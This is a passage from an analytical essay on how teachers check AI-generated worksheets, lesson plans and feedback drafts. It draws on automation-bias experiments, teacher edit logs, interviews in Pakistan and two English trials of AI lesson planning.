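AI drafts do well on the criteria that teachers already use. A chatbot can rewrite a maths problem around baseball, produce it at three levels of difficulty and deliver it as text that the teacher can edit. It also replaces the search for materials, which took one of Polikoff and Dean's interviewees about three hours each time. But that search involved comparing and rejecting alternatives. A teacher who gets one worksheet in under a minute has nothing to compare it with unless she asks for another.

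A teacher who uses a chatbot also loses the chance to judge material by its author. Marketplace users learn which sellers to trust. One interviewee followed sellers on Instagram and knew which were good at grammar and which at novels. Schwartz (2018) reported in *On 'Teachers Pay Teachers,' Some Sellers Are Profiting From Stolen Work* that some sellers were profiting from other people's work, so a seller's name was never fully reliable. Still, a good unit on *Hamlet* was some evidence that the same seller's unit on *Macbeth* would be good. A chatbot's brand name is weaker evidence, because the same product writes about every subject.

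A new AI worksheet has no star ratings, but this is a small loss because ratings varied so little. The lack of previous users matters more, because no other teacher has had a chance to find the worksheet's errors and get them corrected. The average item that Polikoff and Dean reviewed on Teachers Pay Teachers had more than 300 comments. If 300 teachers use a worksheet, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of noticing a particular error and getting the seller to correct it, the chance that the error remains is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

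This calculation probably overstates how well marketplaces correct errors. Earlier use helps only if users report the errors they find and somebody fixes them. Few of the interviewees ever contacted a seller, mostly because they did not want to criticise a colleague, and one who complained about typos never heard back. If each user has a 0.1 percent chance of getting an error fixed, the error survives 300 users about 74 percent of the time.

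Teachers could also judge a worksheet by how carefully it was written. Typos suggested a careless author, so a teacher who noticed them might check the answers more closely. Appearance was always an unreliable sign, and a literacy coach told Polikoff and Dean that she reminds her teachers that "just because it's cute doesn't mean it's good". But human-written worksheets at least varied in how careful they looked. Chatbots write almost everything in the same clean prose, so a teacher can't use the writing to tell a sound worksheet from a faulty one.

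Teachers also no longer build on one another's checks. When a marketplace seller corrects an answer key, every later buyer gets the correction, but the science teacher who finds the mistake about the pulmonary artery corrects only her own copy. A colleague who asks the same chatbot for the same worksheet will get a different one, with different faults or none, and will have to check it from the beginning. Colleagues can use the science teacher's corrected version only if she chooses to save and share it.

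AI-generated materials are also starting to mix with those made by teachers. Chalkbeat's *learning never slops* describes items on Teachers Pay Teachers that look AI-generated, including a printed alphabet with no letter F and a poster linking a president, an asteroid and resilience. A seller's name on an open marketplace no longer shows that a teacher wrote the worksheet or that anyone has taught with it. OER Commons, a free public library of teaching resources, now requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and rejects websites and tools that appear to be mainly AI-made.

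## Why does lack of time weaken checking?

The science teacher checks new AI worksheets in her own evenings, and usually only her own class benefits. She will probably check less when she has less time. That may be a sensible choice, or a mistake she would correct if she knew about it. Psychologists have found several reasons why people accept a machine's errors, but most of their experiments used mazes, images or simulated control panels, and few used text from a chatbot.

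### Checking as a choice about effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by it, often without realizing it. They asked online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

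Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when checking took more effort. Those who saw only the AI's suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Other participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted, but not when it was a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), presumably because following the list was almost as much work as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

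The AI in these studies was not generative, and none of the participants was responsible for a class. Still, an AI-generated maths answer key is much like the maze that shows no route, because the teacher has to solve the problem to check the answer. An external standard, such as a textbook's own key, is more like the highlighted route and makes checking easier.

### What an extra check is worth

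The same reasoning gives a rule for how long to spend. A longer check pays when

error rate × added chance of catching the error × harm > cost of the extra time

The error rate is the share of items that contain an error. The harm from an error and the effort of checking must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes.

Suppose a teacher uses 20 AI-generated items a week, and that a two-minute skim catches 30 percent of errors while a six-minute check catches 80 percent. Giving every item the six-minute check would take her 80 minutes a week longer than skimming. These numbers are invented, as are the two error rates in the table.

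| Per week | 5 percent error rate | 1 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 1 | 0.2 |
| Errors a skim catches | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Errors a full check catches | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Extra errors the full check stops | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Extra minutes per extra error stopped | 160 | 800 |

The teacher spends two hours and 40 minutes on each additional error she stops at the higher error rate, and more than 13 hours at the lower rate. The chatbot now makes a fifth as many errors, so the same check is worth a fifth as much. Even the skim is harder to justify, because the time per error stopped rises from two hours and 13 minutes to about 11 hours.

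Whether 160 minutes is too long depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a wrong answer confuses the class for ten minutes. If the teacher counts only her own ten minutes, she has no reason to do more than skim. But thirty students also lose ten minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. Counting only the students' time, the full check saves more time than it takes at a 5 percent error rate, but not at 1 percent. The check could be justified at either rate if the error would be in a mark that decides a grade, or if one central check served many classes.

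When teachers lack time, each minute of checking counts for more in the rule. Its value depends on what the teacher would otherwise have done with it, which may be very little on a quiet Sunday and a good deal on a weekday evening with thirty essays still to mark. If pressure doubles the value of each minute, the smallest harm that justifies the full check doubles too, from 160 ordinary minutes to 320.

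Better models therefore give the individual teacher less reason to check, though her students may still be better off. She misses 0.2 errors a week if she fully checks material with a 5 percent error rate, but 0.14 if she only skims material with a 1 percent error rate. That advantage disappears if she uses much more material because the chatbot is better. If she skimmed 60 items a week, she would miss 0.42 errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, makes the same point about a review agency: if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

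### Rational neglect and bias

The behaviour of a teacher who skims for these reasons is better described as rational neglect, because she has judged that a longer check is not worth the time. It is not automation bias, since she has not preferred the machine's answer to other evidence. Nor is it complacency, provided that her estimate of the error rate is about right and she has given due weight to her students' time. To an observer it looks the same as complacency, because in both cases the teacher copies the worksheet after two minutes.

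The difference should appear when conditions change. Someone who rationally neglects checking will check more if the stakes rise, if checking gets easier or if she learns that the chatbot errs more often than she thought, while someone with a strong automation bias may go on accepting its answers. The 50-cent bonus in the maze study was one such test, and people responded to it. This supports the idea that they choose how much to check, though it does not rule out bias in the errors they still accepted.

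Skimming can also be rational for the teacher but bad for her students. If she counts only the ten minutes of confusion she would face herself, she will skim even when a full check would save the class more time than it takes her. Telling her to be more careful won't change her calculation, because she already knows that errors happen and has decided how much time to spend checking for them.

The rule also requires an error rate, which no teacher knows. She has to estimate it from the errors she notices, and if she skims, she will notice too few. In the worked example, where the true rate is 5 percent, she would find about one error every three weeks. If she assumed there were no others, she would estimate the rate at 1.5 percent and see even less reason to check. Her neglect would then have become complacency, even though her attitude to the machine had not changed.

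There is some evidence that people check generative AI more after it has misled them. In a survey for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own verification at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had come across none. More checking could also be the cause rather than the result, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones.

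### Rare errors are easier to miss

The worked example assumes that a six-minute check catches 80 percent of errors however rare they are, which is probably too generous. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects in a simulation of baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

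People who seldom find anything become readier to answer "nothing there", which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which concerns tasks such as spotting rare abnormal blood cells, points out that adding a second reader may not solve the problem. People who see the same run of normal cells tend to drift towards the same answer, so they make the same mistakes.

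Haste also seems to increase misses more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 percent. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.

*Flow-by-Flow* combines the prevalence effect with the time checking takes and concludes that each extra error stopped can take longer to catch as AI gets more accurate. Suppose that, in the worked example, the full check catches only 60 percent of errors once the error rate has fallen to 1 percent, while the skim still catches 30 percent. Each extra error the full check stops then takes 1,333 minutes, up from 800.

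Wolfe's volunteers searched images, where a target can go unseen. A teacher who reads a worksheet line by line sees every question, but she can still accept a faulty one because the last hundred were fine. *EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts caught errors in generative AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. If the prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, they would have caught a smaller share of the errors had only 1 percent of the ratings contained them.

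*EduPanel* also shows that "catching" an error needs a strict definition. The experts often disagreed with a planted error but left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. Only errors that the reviewer corrects should count in the rule.

### Attention shared with other work

A teacher may also spend six minutes checking a worksheet but think about something else for half that time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on automation, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

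*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They often missed faults the system failed to handle, particularly when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when monitoring the gauges was their only job. So they could spot the faults, but their other tasks took up the attention they needed.

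This work predates chatbots by decades, and it concerns gauges that people must watch continuously. A worksheet doesn't change, so a teacher who gets distracted can go back to it. But she often has other work waiting, and it is easy to stop thinking about a draft that looks finished. If the attention account also applies to reviewing worksheets, five quiet minutes may be more effective than ten between emails, and a record of time spent on review would not show the difference.

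Interviews with teachers suggest that a backlog can stop them from considering the effects of AI at all. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed a mathematics teacher at a government school in Pakistan with classes of 50 to 70. Other duties, such as polio campaigns and elections, had taken up a month of lessons. The teacher said of those returning to such a backlog, "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." The teacher, who was among the most cautious users of AI in the study, was predicting how colleagues would behave. A private-school teacher with classes of 6 to 12 refused to lower the standard for AI marking even when short of time. The teacher who expected checking to collapse had far more to check, though the two also differed in many other ways.

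### Fluent text as a sign of accuracy

People in a hurry need a quick way to judge a text, and one of the quickest is how easily it reads. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), participants judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and were more likely to call one true when its colour made it easy to read against the background. The colour had nothing to do with the facts, so ease of reading alone had influenced their judgments.

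Chatbot text reads easily whether or not it is right. A physics teacher whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could give wrong content a polished structure, and that a colleague without a grounding in the subject would pass it on.

Experiments with generative AI support part of this account. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. How work is presented can also make reviewers more confident in their own checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work, where an agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. When the display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, participants found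 errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Neither study isolates the effect of fluency. A direct test would compare how many hurried teachers find the same fault in a polished worksheet and in a clumsy version of it.

### Experiments that vary the time

The experiments described so far mostly explain why people under pressure might check less. Other experiments have set time limits for people using AI advice, with mixed results.

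In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. When timed, participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could overrun it. In the first experiment, every participant worked both with and without the countdown, while in the second, some had it throughout and the rest never had it.

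In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds for each of half the images.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the two photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own.

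| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Low or no pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, first | Share of the AI's wrong or inferior suggestions that people adopted | 51% | 56% (not a significant rise) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second | The same | 41% | 59% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Share of assessments in which a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgement | 7% | 7% |
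| Hua and colleagues | Relative fall in accuracy after people saw a wrong verdict | 31% | 44% (not a significant difference) |

Only the second alien experiment shows a clear rise in accepted errors. The figures in the table are for people who saw the AI's suggestion before answering. Under time pressure, they took 41 seconds per alien instead of 76. Their overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. So relying on the AI was a fairly good way to save time, even though it meant adopting more of its bad suggestions.

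The first experiment may have missed this effect because participants who had worked under time pressure kept working just as fast after the pressure ended. If teachers form habits in the same way, a teacher who learns to skim during a busy term may keep skimming when she has time.

Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger when they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's estimate, but it did not make such errors more frequent. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The comparison is rough because each condition had only 19 such cases. Across all the images, the pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate under pressure and less to their own earlier one. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

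*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment with pathology experts, suggests that time pressure makes professionals less likely to treat an AI's disagreement with their own judgement as a warning. Without time pressure, the experts' readiness to follow the AI depended on how close its estimate was to their own. A countdown weakened that link, lowered their confidence and increased their reliance on the AI.

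Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they saw the faces only briefly. The difference in the table is in that direction, but each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, too few to be conclusive. People changed their answers more often under high pressure, on 17.7 percent of pairs compared with 14.8 percent, partly because their first answers were worse and so disagreed with the system more often.

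The face experiment also shows why accepting an error is not proof of bias. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and participants knew this. They were right 65.3 percent of the time on their own and 78.9 percent with the system's help. They would have done better by accepting every verdict, even the wrong ones. A reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI, and has no quick way to check its output, can easily make that output worse by changing it.

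In some experiments, time pressure has reduced reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered a question, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. This fits the effort account, because keeping their first answer was the quickest option. For a teacher with a finished AI worksheet, however, the quickest option is to accept it, because every correction takes time. The effect of time pressure on reliance may therefore depend largely on whether the default is the person's own work or the AI's.

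Only one of the experiments that set a time limit used generative AI, and it did not test whether people caught errors. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays scored points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating the documents.

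| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the better essays when they had 10 minutes, but the worse ones when they had 30. The individual differences between the 30-minute groups were not significant, but the change in the effect of access between the two time limits was. With the extra 20 minutes, people who worked without the chatbot added about two arguments of their own, meaning ones the chatbot had not given them, while those who had it throughout added only 0.07. Even with 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged the trustworthiness of the documents correctly only 34 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people without it.

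In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot made no errors about the documents, so these participants had few errors to catch. But their results cast doubt on whether extra time alone would improve checking. If teachers behave the same way, one who starts from an AI draft and gets an extra twenty minutes may spend them polishing what the chatbot wrote.

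## What do teachers do with AI drafts, and does lesson quality suffer?

Teachers at work decide for themselves how long to look at a draft and whether to change it, whereas in experiments researchers set the time limit and often choose the errors. Software logs are the most direct record of teachers' decisions, at least for feedback on student work. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed logs covering 1,349 AI drafts and 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform where teachers use a language model to help them comment on short written answers. The teachers passed on 1,050 of the drafts (77.8 percent) unchanged.

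### Mostly unchanged, sometimes shorter

Some teachers edited far more than others. Fifty-seven of the 117 never edited a draft, and half of all the teachers edited fewer than 6 percent of their drafts. A quarter edited more than a third, and the top tenth edited roughly two thirds or more.

The 57 teachers who never edited may not all have been careless. Teachers reviewed an average of 11.5 drafts each, but the standard deviation was 39.6, which is possible only if at least one reviewed more than 140. Most of the others probably reviewed just a few. A teacher who has a 22 percent chance of editing each draft will leave three in a row unchanged almost half the time (0.78³ is about 0.47), so some of the 57 might have edited if they had received more drafts. The 77.8 percent figure also depends heavily on the few teachers who reviewed the most drafts.

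When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the comment. Edited drafts went from 48 words to 41 on average, and most kept much the same meaning. The researchers also distinguished "corrective" comments, which tell the student what is right or wrong with little explanation, from "high-information" comments, which add explanations or strategies. Among the distinct drafts that teachers revised, 60 percent were high-information before the edit and 48 percent afterwards. Borchers and colleagues point out that these cuts can help or harm. A shorter comment is easier to take in, but the teacher may have removed something the student needed.

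A few edits changed the substance. One teacher replaced a message of congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another added a warning about plagiarism, and a third rewrote an English comment in Portuguese. People who rely on a teacher's review usually have edits like these in mind. The researchers give them as examples and do not count how many such edits teachers made.

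### Why an unedited draft may still have been read

Tutoria's teachers did part of the checking before they saw a draft. They first tagged each student's answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The software then sent the question, the answer and the tag to the model, which drafted a comment. By then the teacher had normally read the answer and made the main judgement, so she had good reason to leave a draft unchanged if it matched her judgement. A teacher who asks a chatbot to comment on thirty essays she has not read has no such judgement to compare the drafts with.

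Many of the drafts were also repetitive. Only 834 distinct messages remained after the researchers removed exact duplicates, and a teacher needs just a glance to approve a comment she has approved before.

However, the tag does not guarantee that the explanation is right. Suppose a chemistry student answers that fluorine is more electronegative than iodine, and the teacher tags the answer as correct. The draft contains praise for the student but also the false claim that electronegativity increases down the group. It decreases, which is why the student's answer was right. A teacher who checks only whether the comment matches her tag will miss the error.

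The unchanged acceptance rate cannot show how often that happens. Suppose one draft in ten contains such an error, and consider three teachers:

| Teacher | What she does | Drafts unchanged | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads every draft and fixes every error | 90% | All |
| B | Reads nothing | 100% | None |
| C | Trims the longest drafts without checking the facts | 78% | Few or none |

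Teacher C accepts the smallest share of drafts unchanged and looks the most diligent in the log, but only teacher A protects her students. Most of the real edits shortened the text, so Tutoria's figures could include many teachers like C.

Whether a teacher edits a draft seems to depend partly on its wording. A statistical model using only the text of the drafts could distinguish an edited draft from an unedited one in about 75 percent of pairs, although the uncertainty around that figure was wide. Borchers and colleagues suggest that the rest of the decision depends on information the model did not have, such as the student's answer and the time available. They also warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, because a teacher may accept a draft she dislikes if editing it is too much trouble.

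The data come from several settings, including controlled studies, high-school chemistry classes and university computing courses, so the rate for busy schoolteachers could be higher or lower. The drafts also came from older models. Whatever the teachers' reasons, students received the model's wording almost four times out of five. If the drafts had a bias like the one Tan and colleagues found in essay feedback, editing at this rate would have left most of it in place.

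### Teachers hand over what they can compare with a standard

Logs show what teachers did with drafts they had already requested. Farooq and colleagues studied an earlier decision, which is what teachers are willing to hand over in the first place. Between March and October 2026 they interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and one student. They asked about a range of tasks, and how the teacher would check the output of each. These were the teachers' positions on six of the tasks:

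| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | AI draft or more | Unclear | What teachers check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Textbook chapter |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback to students | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Rubric and their own reading of the work |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | The student's circumstances |
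| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Their own goals for the class |

Teachers hand over part of a task when an external standard, such as a textbook or rubric, defines a correct output and they can compare the draft with it. Farooq and colleagues call this standard-anchored delegation.

An external standard makes checking easier because the teacher only has to compare the draft against it. If she checks whether chapter 4 covers each question, she gets a definite answer each time and is finished after the last question. If she looks for anything that might be wrong with a question, she has no clear point at which to stop, and what she finds depends on what she already knows.

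One computer science teacher at a government school had a chatbot write a twelve-question paper. When he compared it with the textbook, only three or four questions matched. The others were not necessarily wrong, but his students would be examined on the textbook. Without that check, he might well have accepted all twelve. He kept using AI to write papers, and said this comparison turned AI from a risk into an asset.

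The comparison can take a long time, though. At his success rate, a teacher would have to generate between 36 and 48 questions, and look up every one, to fill a twelve-question paper. Writing twelve questions by hand might be quicker. Teachers can avoid some of this work by giving the chatbot the standard before it writes anything. One private-school teacher did this with marking, accepting AI marks on anything other than multiple-choice questions only if the model had received the full rubric.

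One science teacher used AI to prepare a lesson on differentiation, an unfamiliar topic, and failed twice to teach it. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. From then on, the teacher read the textbook first and used AI only after understanding the topic.

Teachers do not always delegate a task to AI, even when it has a standard such as an answer key. The quizzes had answer keys in both kinds of school, but four of the five private-school teachers would let AI do at least a first draft of the marking, compared with one of the six government-school teachers. Several of those who refused thought that students expected to see the teacher's own effort in the marking and would consider AI marking a shortcut.

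The finding that no teacher accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives deserves some caution. Farooq and colleagues reason that teachers keep the objectives for themselves because they judge the rest of the lesson by them. But the interviewers had asked about using AI to format objectives, so the ten teachers who answered that they would use it only for formatting, wording or ideas may partly have been following the question. Pakistan's schools also rely unusually heavily on prescribed textbooks and public examinations. Teachers who choose more of their own content will have fewer written standards to compare a draft with.

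Time for checking was also unequal. Farooq and colleagues found strong signs of institutional support for four of the five private-school teachers and none of the six government-school teachers. Private schools offered planning software and training, and one gave a monthly award for using AI in lesson plans. Most government-school teachers checked drafts alone and had larger classes and more duties outside teaching. They had the least time to look anything up, though they probably had the most to gain from a quick draft.

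### Saying and doing

Farooq and colleagues did not watch anyone work, so their results describe what teachers say they do. Other interview studies similarly describe teachers as active, critical reviewers. In a study by Fredriksson (2025), cited by Borchers and colleagues, trainee English teachers compared their own comments on student texts with AI-generated ones, and often revised or discarded the AI's suggestions, mainly because they were too long and dense. By contrast, half of the teachers on Tutoria changed almost nothing.

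The settings explain some of the gap. Fredriksson's trainees had written their own comments, so they could compare the AI's with them, and they were taking part in an exercise about feedback. A teacher with a queue of answers has neither advantage. Memory may also contribute, because people are more likely to remember drafts they rewrote than drafts they accepted unchanged.

The ambiguity of the word "review" could explain the rest of the gap. Teachers who say they always review AI drafts may mean only that they read them, which edit logs don't record. All 57 of the Tutoria teachers who never edited could truthfully say this. Logs can test whether teachers usually rewrite AI drafts, and most Tutoria teachers did not. Neither claim shows how many errors a teacher catches.

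### Two randomised trials of lesson planning

Two English trials measured the lessons themselves. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools, commissioned both, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), an independent research body, carried them out.

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 teachers who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13. The trial randomly assigned 34 schools to use ChatGPT and 34 to avoid all generative AI for ten weeks in summer 2024. It assigned whole schools because colleagues who plan together might otherwise have shared AI material across groups. The ChatGPT teachers also received an online guide that told them to check the output for mistakes. In weeks six to ten, they spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5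 minutes in the other group.

The second trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. The teacher picks a year group, subject and topic. Aila suggests a learning objective from the national curriculum, then activities, and the teacher refines the plan. Aila therefore drafts the part of the lesson that the teachers in Punjab did themselves. The trial involved 464 primary teachers in 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (2026). The foundation's project page lists 86 schools, which was NFER's recruitment target.

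| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | Ten weeks, summer 2024 | Ten weeks, autumn 2025 |
| Lessons | Science, ages 11–13 | All subjects, ages 7–11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly preparation, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Weekly preparation, AI group | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Time saved | 25.3 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
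| Lessons for which teachers used the tool | About a third | About 7% |
| Quality of resources | No evidence of a difference | "No worse" |

Both trials measured time with weekly diaries. In the study plan for *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Aston and colleagues define preparation as all the work a teacher does for a lesson outside class, including in the evenings and at weekends. That should include time spent checking the AI's output, so the 25-minute saving already accounts for any checking. This counts against the fear that checking takes up all the time saved on drafting. But teachers would save the most time by not checking at all, so the diaries cannot show that anyone checked well.

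The savings are large for such light use. In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) attribute Aila's entire saving to the 7 percent of lessons for which teachers used it. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and she would have saved about 28 minutes on each. Yet the comparison group spent an average of only eight minutes preparing each lesson. The same calculation for the ChatGPT trial, with five one-hour lessons a week, gives a saving of about 15 minutes on each ChatGPT lesson, while lessons prepared without AI took 16 minutes on average.

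Teachers may have reserved the tools for the few lessons they would otherwise have had to plan from scratch, which would explain these numbers. Oak's interim chief executive, John Roberts, gives Hills and Henkel that explanation. It also fits the finding that teachers who used Aila more saved more time, although they chose how much to use it and may have differed in other ways. Some of the recorded saving may instead reflect errors in the diaries. The teachers knew which group they were in, and those who expected AI to save time may have recorded slightly less time than they spent.

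The teachers who used ChatGPT typically spent any time they saved on other planning and teaching tasks or used it to reduce their workload, so it did not necessarily go into checking the drafts. In the British poll that Kenney reports, one teacher in ten said AI had added to their workload.

### How the panels judged quality

Both trials used independent reviewers who did not know which lessons came from which group. The plan for the ChatGPT trial describes the process in detail. Teachers in both groups would send in their materials for three lessons, and the researchers would draw 40 lessons at random, 20 from each group. Five experienced science teachers would each read 16 of them, so that every lesson had two readers. They would score each lesson out of five on four criteria:

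- the clarity of the resources
- how well the activities engage pupils and check their understanding
- suitability for the age and ability of the class
- the quality and accuracy of the science

The panel would then meet, discuss lessons with similar scores, and agree on a ranking from 1 to 40.

Teachers sent in fewer lessons than the researchers had hoped. The panel ranked 30 lessons, 15 from each group, according to the Research Schools Network's *Should we use AI to plan our lessons*. In *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, Poet and Aston, two of the evaluators, add that teachers could choose which lessons to send and probably sent the ones they were happiest with. Materials that teachers used without reading are therefore unlikely to have been included.

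The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the lessons' ranking. In effect, the test pairs every ChatGPT-group lesson with every lesson from the other group and counts how often each group's lesson ranks higher. With 15 lessons in each group, there are 225 pairs. If the groups are equally good, each should rank higher in about half of them. The difference is statistically significant only if one group ranks higher in at least 161 pairs, or 72 percent.

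The ChatGPT group's lessons could have come out worse in 70 percent of the pairs and the result would still have been "no evidence of a difference". If lessons prepared without AI were really better in 64 percent of pairs, which statisticians usually consider a medium-sized effect, a test of this size would detect the difference about one time in four. If they were really better in 80 percent of pairs, the chance of a significant result would be well over four in five, so the test would probably have detected a very large drop in quality.

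"No worse" is a stronger claim than "no evidence of a difference", at least in its technical sense. To support it, researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest loss of quality that they would consider unimportant. They then estimate the difference between the groups, together with a confidence interval, the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The new material counts as no worse only if

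lower end of the interval for (AI group − comparison group) > −margin

Suppose the margin is one point on the 20-point scale and the AI group scores 0.3 points lower on average. If the interval runs from −0.8 to +0.2, the researchers can conclude that the AI material is no worse, because the largest plausible loss is under a point. If it runs from −2.3 to +1.7, they can't, because a loss of two points is still plausible. Neither difference is statistically significant, since both intervals include zero, but only the first result is reassuring, because the second mainly reflects a sample that was too small.

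The plan for the ChatGPT trial set no margin for how much worse lesson quality could be and still count as "no worse", and its test looked only for a difference. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* calls the Aila group's resources "no worse", but its summary gives neither a margin nor the number of lessons reviewed. The phrase may therefore mean only that reviewers found no clear difference, as in the ChatGPT trial. Announcing the Aila results, the foundation's chief executive, Becky Francis, went further and said two trials had shown that AI can save preparation time "without harming quality". The evidence for time savings is much stronger than the evidence on quality. The foundation rates both trials as highly secure, but that rating applies to the time results.

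### What the trials leave untested

These two trials are still the best evidence that teachers can manage AI drafts. They covered more than 700 teachers in real schools for most or all of a term. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI groups had better or faster teachers. The teachers chose when to use the tool, as they would in normal work, and blind reviewers found no sign that their pupils got worse materials. Teachers who passed on the software's output regardless of quality would not have got this result with tools as weak as the free version of ChatGPT was in 2024.

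The panels' ratings do not show that teachers caught errors. Suppose ordinary lessons contain half a fault each on average, and teachers add no new faults when they edit. AI lessons would match the ordinary ones if the drafts contained two faults and teachers removed three quarters of them, or if the drafts contained half a fault and teachers removed none. The panels would see lessons with the same number of faults in both cases, but the teachers' review would have protected students only in the first.

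A third set of lessons, taken from ChatGPT without any teacher involvement, would have helped distinguish between these explanations. If the panel had ranked those raw drafts well below the finished lessons, that would have shown that the teachers improved them. The researchers also planned to collect the ChatGPT group's transcripts, and comparing these with the finished lessons would show what each teacher changed. Poet and Aston say that teachers rarely asked ChatGPT to refine its output. Aila's users seem to have been more active, since many adapted its material before using it in class. But as with the edits on Tutoria, these adaptations may not have been corrections.

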